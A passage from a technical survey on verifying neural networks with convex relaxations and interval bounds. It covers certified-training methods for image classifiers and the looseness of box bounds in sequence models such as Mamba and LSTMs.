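In real arithmetic, a linear relaxation solves the three-point task completely. For 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−a, a], the linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs are (x + a)/2 and (a − x)/2. Their sum is a, which gives the exact lower bound 1 − a.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which functions have a network with exact bounds on every box. They compare boxes and DeepPoly with two tighter methods. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines for each unsettled ReLU, 0 and the ReLU's input, along with the upper line. This is the tightest convex description of one ReLU on its own. Multi-neuron relaxations describe several ReLUs in a layer jointly. For continuous piecewise-linear functions of one input, the results are:

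| Method | Every increasing or decreasing function | Every convex function | Every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

Boxes are exact for increasing functions because a network can build these functions by adding clipped ramps like the one in the earlier example. Every ramp is lowest at the left end of the input interval and highest at the right end, so adding the ramps' intervals gives the exact range of the function.

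A tighter relaxation can also be exact on more of the networks that compute the same function. For example, the absolute value of x equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x. A version of DeepPoly that always uses 0 as the lower line gives the exact minimum for the first formula, but only −x as a lower bound for the second. The triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum for both because it also uses the lower line x for ReLU(x). When a one-hidden-layer network computes a convex function with many bends, the ReLU at each bend can open to the left or to the right, so the number of possible networks doubles with each bend. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of these networks, while this version of DeepPoly is exact for only one.

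With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot bound the maximum of two numbers exactly. The maximum can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). On the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], the relaxation gives it the upper bound (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), where the true value is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box. Near some point on the line x = y, every unsettled ReLU in such a network switches on that line. There the network reduces to a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y), and the same error appears on a smaller scale.

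The maximum rises with both inputs, so its true range is easy to compute from two corners of the box. As in the earlier lattice example, a verifier that treats the maximum as a basic operation gives tighter bounds, and here they are exact.

Multi-neuron relaxations have limits too. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even the tightest layer-by-layer convex relaxation can be wrong by any amount on some network. In the paper's example, the first hidden layer can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), which any convex set containing both points must include. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce.

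Changing the network can remove the error. Mao and colleagues show that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by a network for which a multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds. Adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLUs to an existing network is enough to make its bounds exact under such a relaxation. No relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can give exact bounds for every function, because the maximum function is a counterexample.

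### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

Mirman and colleagues present their impossibility theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, which in 2021 were about 60% and more than 95% respectively on CIFAR-10. But the theorem does not limit certified accuracy, which is measured at one fixed radius, because it requires proofs at every radius up to half the distance between points. If the boxes of the chosen radius around differently labelled images in a finite set never touch, some continuous function separates the classes with a margin. By the theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev, some ReLU network then has 100% certified accuracy on those images with plain boxes.

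Such a network could memorize the images, so we can't infer from its existence how accurate it would be on new ones. It could also be far too large to build, and none of the theorems shows that training would produce it.

More precise abstractions don't necessarily work better in training. Mao, Müller and colleagues point out that training methods based on boxes consistently outperform those based on tighter bounds. Baader and colleagues (2024) suggest that tighter relaxations could produce better networks if they weren't so much harder to optimize, but their theorems concern only which networks exist.

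## Image classifiers trained to suit box bounds

The known constructions of networks with nearly exact box bounds are far too large to build. In practice, researchers train a network on its own box bounds, as Gowal and colleagues did. The resulting networks are easier to verify but less accurate, and researchers have since mostly tried to recover some of the lost accuracy.

### The box loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. If m_i is the margin by which the true class's logit exceeds the logit of wrong class i, the loss on one image is

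log(1 + sum over i of e^(−m_i)).

Robust training should instead use the largest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. Computing this loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so IBP training replaces every margin with its lower bound from a box pass. The loss falls as margins grow, so the resulting loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss.

With margins of 2 and 3 over two wrong classes, the clean loss (the loss on the unchanged image) is 0.17. If the box lower bounds on those margins are −1 and 0.5, the box loss is 1.46. A box loss below log 2, about 0.69, proves that the image is robust, because any lower bound of zero or less would bring the sum inside the logarithm to at least 2.

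Early in training the boxes are much too wide for this to work at the full radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual remedy. Training may start with a few warm-up epochs (passes through the training images) on the clean loss alone. The radius then grows from zero to its final value during a ramp-up, which took hundreds of epochs in the original method of Gowal and colleagues. Recent schedules increase it exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. Meanwhile the network trains on

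κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · box loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Later work shortened the ramp-up by starting from smaller random weights, which stop the box widths from exploding with depth, and by adding normalization layers. The final training radius can also be larger than the radius in the requirement, which sometimes raises certified accuracy.

### What the box loss favours

A small linear example shows how the box loss can trade accuracy for provability. The hidden neurons are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the margin of the true class is

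(x₁ + x₂) + t(x₁ − x₂),

where training can change only t. Image A is the point (1, 0.5) and image B is (1, −3). Each input may change by up to 0.6.

| | t = 0 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on A | 1.5 | 2 |
| True lower bound around A | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Box lower bound around A | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Margin on B | −2 | 2 |
| True lower bound around B | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| Box lower bound around B | −3.2 | −0.4 |

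At t = 1 the margin is 2x₁, and the network is correct and robust on both images. Box bounds can't prove robustness for either image because they miss the cancellation of x₂. At t = 0 nothing cancels and the bounds are exact, but the network misclassifies B. No value of t allows both a box proof for A and a correct label for B, since the proof requires t below about 0.43 and the label requires t above 0.5.

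Suppose nine images in ten are like A. Minimizing the box loss alone puts t very close to 0, so the network is provably robust on 90% of the images and wrong on the other 10%. With κ fixed at 0.5, the best t is about 0.8. The network then classifies every image correctly, but the box bounds can't prove that it is robust on any of them.

Training the first layer as well would solve the problem in this example. If both hidden neurons computed x₁, the margin at t = 1 would still be 2x₁, and the box bounds would be exact. In an image classifier, however, the same neurons serve many classes, and one class may require a sum where another requires a difference. A wider layer has more room for separate neurons. This fits the finding by Mao, Müller and colleagues, as summarized by Xie and Alanwar, that propagation tightness, the ratio of the true radius to the box radius, increases during IBP training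 once the network is wide enough.

### Mixing box bounds with attacks

Adversarial training attacks each image and trains on the worst version found. It gives much better accuracy than IBP training, but verifiers can prove very little about the resulting networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports results for two such networks on CIFAR-10. The network trained for a radius of 2/255 correctly classified 88.23% of the clean test images and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images robust. The network trained for a radius of 8/255 classified 78.16% correctly on clean images and 41.62% under AutoAttack, and the verifier proved no images robust.

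The true worst-case loss is at least the attack loss, because an attack may miss the worst image, and at most the box loss. Successors to IBP training use losses closer to the true value.

CROWN-IBP lowers the upper bound on the worst-case loss. It uses boxes for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output, so it needs just one backward substitution. Training usually shifts from these bounds to plain boxes as the perturbation radius is ramped up. Both bounds are valid, so the training loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss throughout.

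SABR passes a smaller box through the network. It attacks the image, then places a box of radius τε around the point that the attack found, with τ between 0 and 1, and shifts the centre if necessary to keep the small box inside the original one. The box loss on this smaller set contains much less looseness. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but reduces its influence:

α · box loss + (1 − α) · attack loss.

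Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP guarantees an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If an attack finds a loss of 0.1, the true worst case is 2 and the box loss is 3, then MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.39, well below the true worst case. SABR can miss a misclassified image outside its small box. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust, but the final certificates are still sound because the verifier checks the full input set after training.

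The weight on the box loss can be small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied it between 0.05 and 0.0005 for a related method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

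An earlier method, IBP-R, uses box bounds only in a penalty. For a ReLU whose input range [l, u] includes both negative and positive values, the triangle relaxation covers an area of −l·u/2, which is 1.5 for [−1, 3]. De Palma and colleagues use the sum of these areas as the penalty and train on attacks over a radius at least 1.6 times the one they want to certify. They drop the penalty for an image if the attack succeeds, because tighter bounds can't prove a requirement that fails. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the networks averaged 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy.

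### What a slower verifier adds

SABR and MTL-IBP networks can have loose bounds over the full input set, since their training doesn't require those bounds to be tight enough to certify robustness. Many of their certificates therefore require branch and bound. The published MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 51.35% certified accuracy with a fast incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

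Kaulen and colleagues also retrained networks with published settings for four methods and tested them with CROWN and with attacks. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove:

| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Proved by CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
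| SABR | 2/255 | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.83% | 33.13% | 35.68% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 51.67% | 34.47% | 38.77% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% |

At 2/255, a complete verifier could add at most 4.3 percentage points for the IBP network but up to 18.7 for the MTL-IBP network. The older methods would look better if only a fast verifier were used. CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than box bounds, so a single box pass would probably prove less than the table shows, especially for SABR and MTL-IBP.

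Complete verification can take longer than many users would accept. In the main experiments of Kaulen and colleagues, checking the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total time to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the best networks.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

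Training with boxes usually produces better networks than training with tighter bounds, although boxes prove much less about ordinary networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues investigated why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). They trained networks with five kinds of bounds and verified each network with the same bounds used to train it. They measured tightness on one ordinary MNIST network by plotting the share of images each method verified as the radius grew and taking the area under the curve, where a larger area means tighter bounds.

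| Bounds | Tightness score | Proved after training, MNIST at 0.3 | Proved after training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic interval | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (linear bounds at the output only) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Boxes also won in most of their other experiments, though CROWN-IBP was slightly better on one network for clothing images.

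If a method's bounds are always at least as tight as box bounds, it proves everything that boxes prove about the best box-trained network, so the best possible network for that method is at least as good. Symbolic intervals meet this condition, yet training with them produced worse networks, so gradient descent must have failed to find the good weights. Earlier papers had suggested that tighter bounds restrict the network too much or make optimization harder, but they didn't explain why.

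Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1], has a true minimum of 1 for any w between −1 and 1, and the box lower bound is also 1. CROWN gives 1 when w is at most 0, because it uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU. When w is just above 0, it switches to the line x + w, and its lower bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on one side of the jump doesn't reflect the bound on the other side.

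The second reason is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. Box bounds are piecewise linear as the first-layer weights move in a fixed direction. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) at every unsettled ReLU, and these fractions multiply and add up through the layers into a ratio of polynomials. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons, the analysis gives only an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree of these polynomials, but this suggests a loss with many places where gradient descent can get stuck.

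Of the five kinds of bounds, only boxes avoid both jumps and sensitivity. Symbolic intervals jump when a ReLU becomes settled, zonotopes are continuous but sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both problems. The five methods differ in many ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a cause. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, in which they loosened box bounds by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version always added 1 at each end, which kept the bounds continuous. Other versions added a varying amount of up to 1, which made the bounds tighter but introduced jumps. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 80.0% for the continuous version, 81.8% for a version with few jumps, and 57.0% for the version with the most jumps. Many jumps can therefore make training much less effective even when the bounds are tighter, while a few may do little harm.

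The problems with existing methods were hard to remove. For example, making CROWN always use the line x + w removes the jump at w = 0 but creates another where the ReLU becomes inactive. Removing both jumps makes the bounds much looser. None of the modified methods outperformed boxes.

Gaussian loss smoothing, a later method that De Palma cites, aims to make training with tight relaxations practical. It averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that IBP training increases propagation tightness and that training without IBP doesn't, as Melis and colleagues report. The tightness scores in the table come from an ordinary network, so they don't predict how loose boxes will be on a network trained with them. The leading methods still use boxes, but combine them with attacks to lose less accuracy.

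### Retuning the older methods

Papers on certified training usually report one network per method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods across a range of trade-offs. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search ran 300 trials that varied settings such as the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius, κ, τ and α. It kept each network that no other beat on both kinds of accuracy. Fast incomplete verification guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. All the networks had the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

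These are the networks with the highest certified accuracy among those that Kaulen and colleagues list for comparison with earlier papers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | TinyImageNet at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
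| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At 8/255, plain IBP remains competitive, with certified accuracy within a percentage point of every other method's. All four methods contributed networks to the combined set of best trade-offs. Another IBP network reached 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 48.94% and 34.97% in an earlier paper. The improvement came partly from giving the clean loss more weight for longer, which recent papers had stopped doing. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. At smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better.

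Small differences in the table mean little. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to half a percentage point. The search used only one run per setting, so it could select settings that did well by chance.

The numbers are also too optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using results on the test images and then reported accuracy on the same images. They call this "clearly problematic" but did it because earlier papers had. For CIFAR-10, they repeated the search, using a fifth of the training images for tuning and keeping the test images for the final evaluation. At 2/255, every trade-off from the new search was worse than at least one from the original, and at 8/255 almost every one was. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, if the networks weren't trained on the held-out fifth.

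### Accuracies on the 2026 benchmark

Kaulen also supplied six MTL-IBP networks for VNN-COMP 2026, in a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. Ladner and colleagues give their results with α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images each, again with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, to show the highest value that a better verifier could reach:

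| Data and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
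| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the wide network may still be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 1,433 of its images. At 8/255, a better verifier would make little difference, and improving the result requires a different network. Even if every image that timed out were robust, the standard network would still fail on about 36% of the test images that it classifies correctly when unperturbed.

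Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. The competition used 60 of the checks, ten from each network. Six of the ten from each network had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out, so the benchmark is much harder than a random sample of test images.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher, although verifiers can prove almost nothing about the teacher. The student has the same architecture and learns to imitate the teacher, while box bounds keep the student verifiable.

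De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks just before their last affine layer. It starts from CC-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the margins from the attack and the box before computing the loss. CC-Dist applies the same mixture to the student's last hidden layer and penalizes the largest distance from the teacher's values on the clean image. These are averages over six runs, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

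| Data and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

The teacher improved clean accuracy by one to three points. Certified accuracy rose by about a point or less, and the change at 8/255 was within the noise.

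AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a loss that trains the student to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin between classes grows, but AD-CERT sets a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the student's target margin is log 7, about 1.95. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it reached 40.06% and 28.19%.

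Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%), while CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy (81.04% against 79.21%). But they had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist had reached about 64% certified accuracy in De Palma's own experiments, so the comparison probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage.

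At 8/255, both methods have certified accuracy well below that of SortNet, a network built from operations that cannot amplify a change in the input. Melis and colleagues list SortNet with 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, the latter about 4.5 points above AD-CERT's. At 2/255 the order reverses, and SortNet's certified accuracy of 56.94% is about eight points below AD-CERT's.

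## Sequence models: where boxes stay exact and where they diverge

An image classifier has a fixed number of layers, but a sequence model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and updates an internal state after each, so a box must pass through the same kind of update hundreds or thousands of times. Even a small loss of precision per update can make the bounds too loose to be useful. Xie and Alanwar studied when this happens in models with a state of fixed size, such as the state-space model Mamba. IBP suits these models because updating the box takes the same amount of computation for every token. Most verifiers for sequence models instead unroll the model over the text into one long network, so they take longer on longer texts.

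### Two ways to lose precision

The state after token t is

h_t = T_t h_{t−1} + u_t.

The transition matrix T_t determines how much of the old state is kept and how its coordinates mix. The injection u_t adds information from the new token. In the simplest layers, the coordinates, or channels, don't mix, and each follows h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t with a decay a_t between 0 and 1.

IBP can lose precision within a single step. A change to a token's embedding (the vector that represents it) makes both a_t and u_t uncertain, and IBP computes a separate interval for each. In a minGRU layer, for example, the new state is (1 − z)h + zg, where the gate z and the candidate value g depend on the token. If h and g are both 1 and z lies in [0.4, 0.6], the new state is always 1. But IBP computes the interval [0.4, 0.6] for both (1 − z)h and zg, then adds them to get [0.8, 1.2].

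IBP can also lose precision across steps, when unreachable states in one box produce further unreachable states in the next. Xie and Alanwar call boxes "exact in time" if this never happens, so taking the best box at every step always gives the smallest box around the reachable states. The definition takes the intervals for a_t and u_t as given, so boxes can be exact in time and still very loose.

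### The wrapping effect

The loss across steps is the wrapping effect, which also occurred with the robot whose next positions lay on a diagonal. Moore's classical example is a square that rotates without changing size. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) explains that the box around a square turned by an angle θ is |cos θ| + |sin θ| times as wide as the square. At 45 degrees the factor is √2, or about 1.41. Eight such turns bring the square back to where it started, but a verifier that draws a new box after every turn ends with a box 16 times as wide as the square.

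Boxes can grow in this way even when the system shrinks. Xie and Alanwar scale Moore's example so that it does. The state has two coordinates and follows

h_t = U h_{t−1} + b x_t, with U = 0.6 × [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and b = (½, ½).

It starts at zero, and each input x_t may lie anywhere in [−ε, ε]. Multiplying by U turns the state by 45 degrees and scales its length by 0.6√2, about 0.85. Old disturbances therefore fade, and the length of the state never exceeds

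ε / (√2 (1 − 0.6√2)) ≈ 4.7ε.

The box rule uses |U|, whose four entries are all 0.6. If both coordinates have radius r, each new radius is 0.6r + 0.6r + ε/2 = 1.2r + ε/2. If the radius starts at zero, it is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) after t steps. The growth factor of 1.2 is the product of the shrinking factor (0.85) and the wrapping factor (1.41).

| Steps | True radius of the first coordinate | Box radius |
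|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| 3 | 1.46ε | 1.82ε |
| 10 | 2.5ε | 13ε |
| 20 | 2.9ε | 93ε |
| 50 | 3.0ε | 22,749ε |

*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes the same behaviour for repeated multiplication by any matrix A. The true values converge if the spectral radius of A, its long-run growth factor, is below 1. Interval arithmetic multiplies the interval widths at each step by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, whose spectral radius can be above 1 even when A's is below 1. In the example, the spectral radius is 0.85 for A and 1.2 for |A|.

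A disk avoids the problem because it is still a disk after a rotation. If a complex number represents the two coordinates, multiplying by U scales the radius by 0.85, and the injection adds about 0.71ε. The radius therefore never exceeds 4.7ε.

Disks lose some precision too. The injection moves the state along a line segment, and a disk around that segment includes points on either side of it. But Xie and Alanwar prove that this loss doesn't build up. After any number of steps, the disk's radius is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state. This bound doesn't limit the looseness in every direction, so a disk can be much looser than a box if the output depends on only one of the two coordinates.

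### Three kinds of transition

Whether boxes are exact in time depends on the transition:

| Transition | Layers | Boxes over many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels with nonnegative decays | Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real decays | exact in time |
| Pairs of coordinates that rotate as they shrink | S4D with complex decays, S5, LRU | can diverge |
| Gates that read the old state | LSTM, GRU | can widen until the activation functions cap them |

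With nonnegative decays, the largest possible state after a token comes from the largest possible state before it, so the model can reach both ends of the interval. For a decay of 0.9 and injections in [−0.1, 0.1], the radius approaches 1, and the true state also approaches 1 if every injection is 0.1. Decays in Mamba and minGRU depend on the token, but the same argument holds once IBP has an interval for each decay. But in a stack of layers, the first layer's state links the second layer's inputs at different tokens, and boxes discard those links when they compute the second layer's coefficients.

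S4D appears in two rows of the table, so you can't tell from an architecture's name alone whether boxes will work. The result for disks holds only when the rotations don't depend on the text. When they do, as in a complex version of Mamba, no fixed factor bounds how loose the disks can get.

An LSTM is a recurrent network that multiplies its signals by gates between 0 and 1 and passes them through tanh. To show that boxes can fail on an LSTM even when the network is well behaved, Xie and Alanwar built one with two hidden neurons, constant gates and the same rotating matrix U. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the box was 0.943 wide in each coordinate after 400 steps, while the true state varied by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ over 2,000 random input sequences. The box stopped growing only because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

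Making ε smaller only delays this. For every positive ε, the box eventually becomes at least 0.943 wide, although the true set of states shrinks in proportion to ε. The box gets halfway to that width after 14 steps for ε = 0.01 and after 90 steps for ε = 10⁻⁸.

### Looseness in trained models

Xie and Alanwar tested these predictions on small classifiers that label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The recurrent models had two layers of width 64 and no pretraining, so the numbers may be very different for large language models. Each review was at most 512 tokens long and came after up to 4,096 tokens of licence text.

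In the first experiment, every coordinate of every embedding could change by 10⁻⁸. This is far too small to be a realistic attack, but it shows how the bounds spread. The lower bound on the winning class's margin falls when the inputs may change. Looseness here is that fall divided by the worst fall that the network's gradients predict, so 1 means no loss. These are ranges of medians over 200 reviews:

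| Model and method | Looseness |
|---|---|
| S4D with real decays, boxes | 508 to 906 |
| minGRU, boxes | 20,700 to 29,900 |
| Mamba, boxes | 29,500 to 178,000 |
| The same three architectures after certified training, boxes | 1.65 to 2.01 |
| S4D with complex decays, disks | 5,200 to 6,200 |
| S4D with complex decays, boxes, review alone | about 10⁶⁵ |

Boxes are exact in time but still very loose on ordinary Mamba models, so nearly all of the looseness must come from computing the coefficients. As expected, the looseness hardly depended on the length of the text. Going from 256 to 4,096 tokens of licence text multiplied it by between 0.69 and 1.06 in every model with nonnegative decays. The theory doesn't fully explain why length had so little effect. It guarantees only that, for small enough changes, the looseness stays below some limit at every length, and that limit could be extremely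 large.

Certified training on box bounds removed almost all the looseness, as it does in image classifiers, but it also lowered accuracy. The certified models in the table classified 76.5% to 80% of the 200 reviews correctly, compared with 85% to 89.5% for the ordinary models.

The complex model gives the cleanest comparison, because Xie and Alanwar ran boxes and disks on the same weights and reviews. About 86% of its rotating pairs had a box growth factor of at least 1, and the largest factor was 1.39 per token. With 4,096 tokens of licence text, the box bounds overflowed double precision on every review. An alternative to disks is to keep boxes but use coordinates that turn along with each pair. The transition is then just a positive decay, and boxes are exact in time again. The slanted coordinates for neural controllers are based on a similar idea.

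For LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler kind of gated network), the boxes reached their maximum width within the review, even for changes of 10⁻¹⁰. Lengthening the licence text therefore did not loosen them by the factor of at least ten that Xie and Alanwar had predicted. No gated model had a certified review at any length. The boxes widened because, in the median review, the interval calculation multiplied widths by between 1.2 and 2.3 per token, even though the true effect of a small change to the state shrank over time. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ to one token widened the box to half its maximum within 25 to 44 tokens.

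### How far back a proof can reach

The second experiment measured how much a single token could change before the verifier failed to prove the prediction. The table gives the median of this radius for one training run of each model. Distance is the number of tokens between the changed token and the end of the text. A radius of 0 means that the method proved nothing.

| Model | Method | Distance 1 | Distance 16 | Distance 128 | Distance 1,024 |
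|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Box | 0.022 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| GRU | Zonotope | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.0081 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| LSTM | Box | 0.030 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | Zonotope | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.0024 |
| Mamba | Box | 0.000075 | 0.000059 | 0.00025 | 0.00068 |
| S4D, real decays | Box | 0.0019 | 0.0073 | 0.016 | 0.056 |

On the gated models, boxes proved nothing for any review at distances of 128 or more. On Mamba and S4D, the box radius grew with distance because a distant token has less influence on the prediction. But at distance 1, the GRU's box radius was almost 300 times Mamba's. Exactness in time describes how bounds change along the text, and a model that has it can still start with very poor bounds.

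The zonotopes in the table keep 2,048 noise symbols and enclose the rest in a box after every token. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that these zonotopes would retain at least a tenth of their distance-1 radius at distance 1,024 on 80% of the reviews. The actual share was 0% for the GRU and between 14% and 58.5% for the LSTM, depending on the training run. Larger budgets raised the shares, which were 76% for the GRU and 100% for the LSTM with 16,384 symbols in a smaller test on one run. With that many symbols, one bound took 48 seconds for the GRU and 71 seconds for the LSTM, compared with about 0.4 seconds for a box. Nobody knows whether some shape of fixed size could follow a gated model indefinitely.

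At distance 64, CROWN retained at least a tenth of its radius on all 20 reviews tested for each gated model. Computing one bound at that distance took 160 to 181 seconds, and the time grew roughly with the square of the distance. CROWN-IBP, which uses boxes for the hidden values and linear bounds only at the end, proved nothing from distance 64 on. The boxes in the middle of the calculation therefore ruin the bounds, and a better final step can't repair them.

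On the other models, tighter methods were not always worth the extra computation. On the S4D model with real decays at distance 512, a zonotope with 256 symbols was often worse than a box, probably because the zonotope's linear approximations are poor over large changes. On the complex model at distance 128, CROWN proved a radius about 22 times as large as disks did, but took 67 seconds per bound, compared with 0.1 seconds for disks. On Mamba, CROWN's bounds became infinite or undefined during the search for a radius in 39 of 40 cases.

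These comparisons also revealed errors in auto_LiRPA, the software library that supplied CROWN. In one test, CROWN's lower bound on the margin exceeded the margin of an allowed input, which can't happen with a sound verifier. Xie and Alanwar traced this to two faults. For x² on an interval such as [0.5, 1.5], the library replaced a correct upper line with a tangent, which gave an upper bound of 2 when the true maximum is 2.25. Its upper lines were also too flat on intervals narrower than 10⁻⁸. In long texts, the effect of a change fades with distance, which produces thousands of these narrow intervals. Xie and Alanwar worked around both faults before running the comparison.

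### Proofs for contexts of any length

A user can put any amount of text before the part that matters, so a proof for one length may not be enough. With nonnegative decays, the verifier can calculate where the box will settle without running the model on longer and longer inputs. For a channel with a decay of exactly 0.9 and injections in [0.9, 1.1], the centre settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the radius at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the box converges to [9, 11].

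Xie and Alanwar extend this to a passage that repeats forever. They treat one copy of the passage as a single step, find the box that this step maps to itself, and pass the result to the next layer. The changes may differ from copy to copy, as long as every token stays in its box.

This proof covers only the limit. In the example, the state after one token is about 1, outside [9, 11]. A second kind of proof covers every number of repetitions, including none, by combining the paths that start from zero and from the limit. Here the combined box is [0, 11].

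The time for either proof doesn't depend on the number of repetitions. For ten reviews and a passage of 1,024 tokens, the proof for all lengths took 2.1 seconds on Mamba. An ordinary box pass took 16 seconds for 16,384 tokens of context and cannot cover every length.

The combined box is much wider, however. Even with an injection of exactly 1, the box would be [0, 10], because it must contain every state the model passes through on the way to the limit. On the ordinary models with nonnegative decays and changes of 10⁻⁸, the proof for the limit succeeded on 84% to 93.5% of the reviews, while the proof for every number of repetitions succeeded on at most 0.5%.

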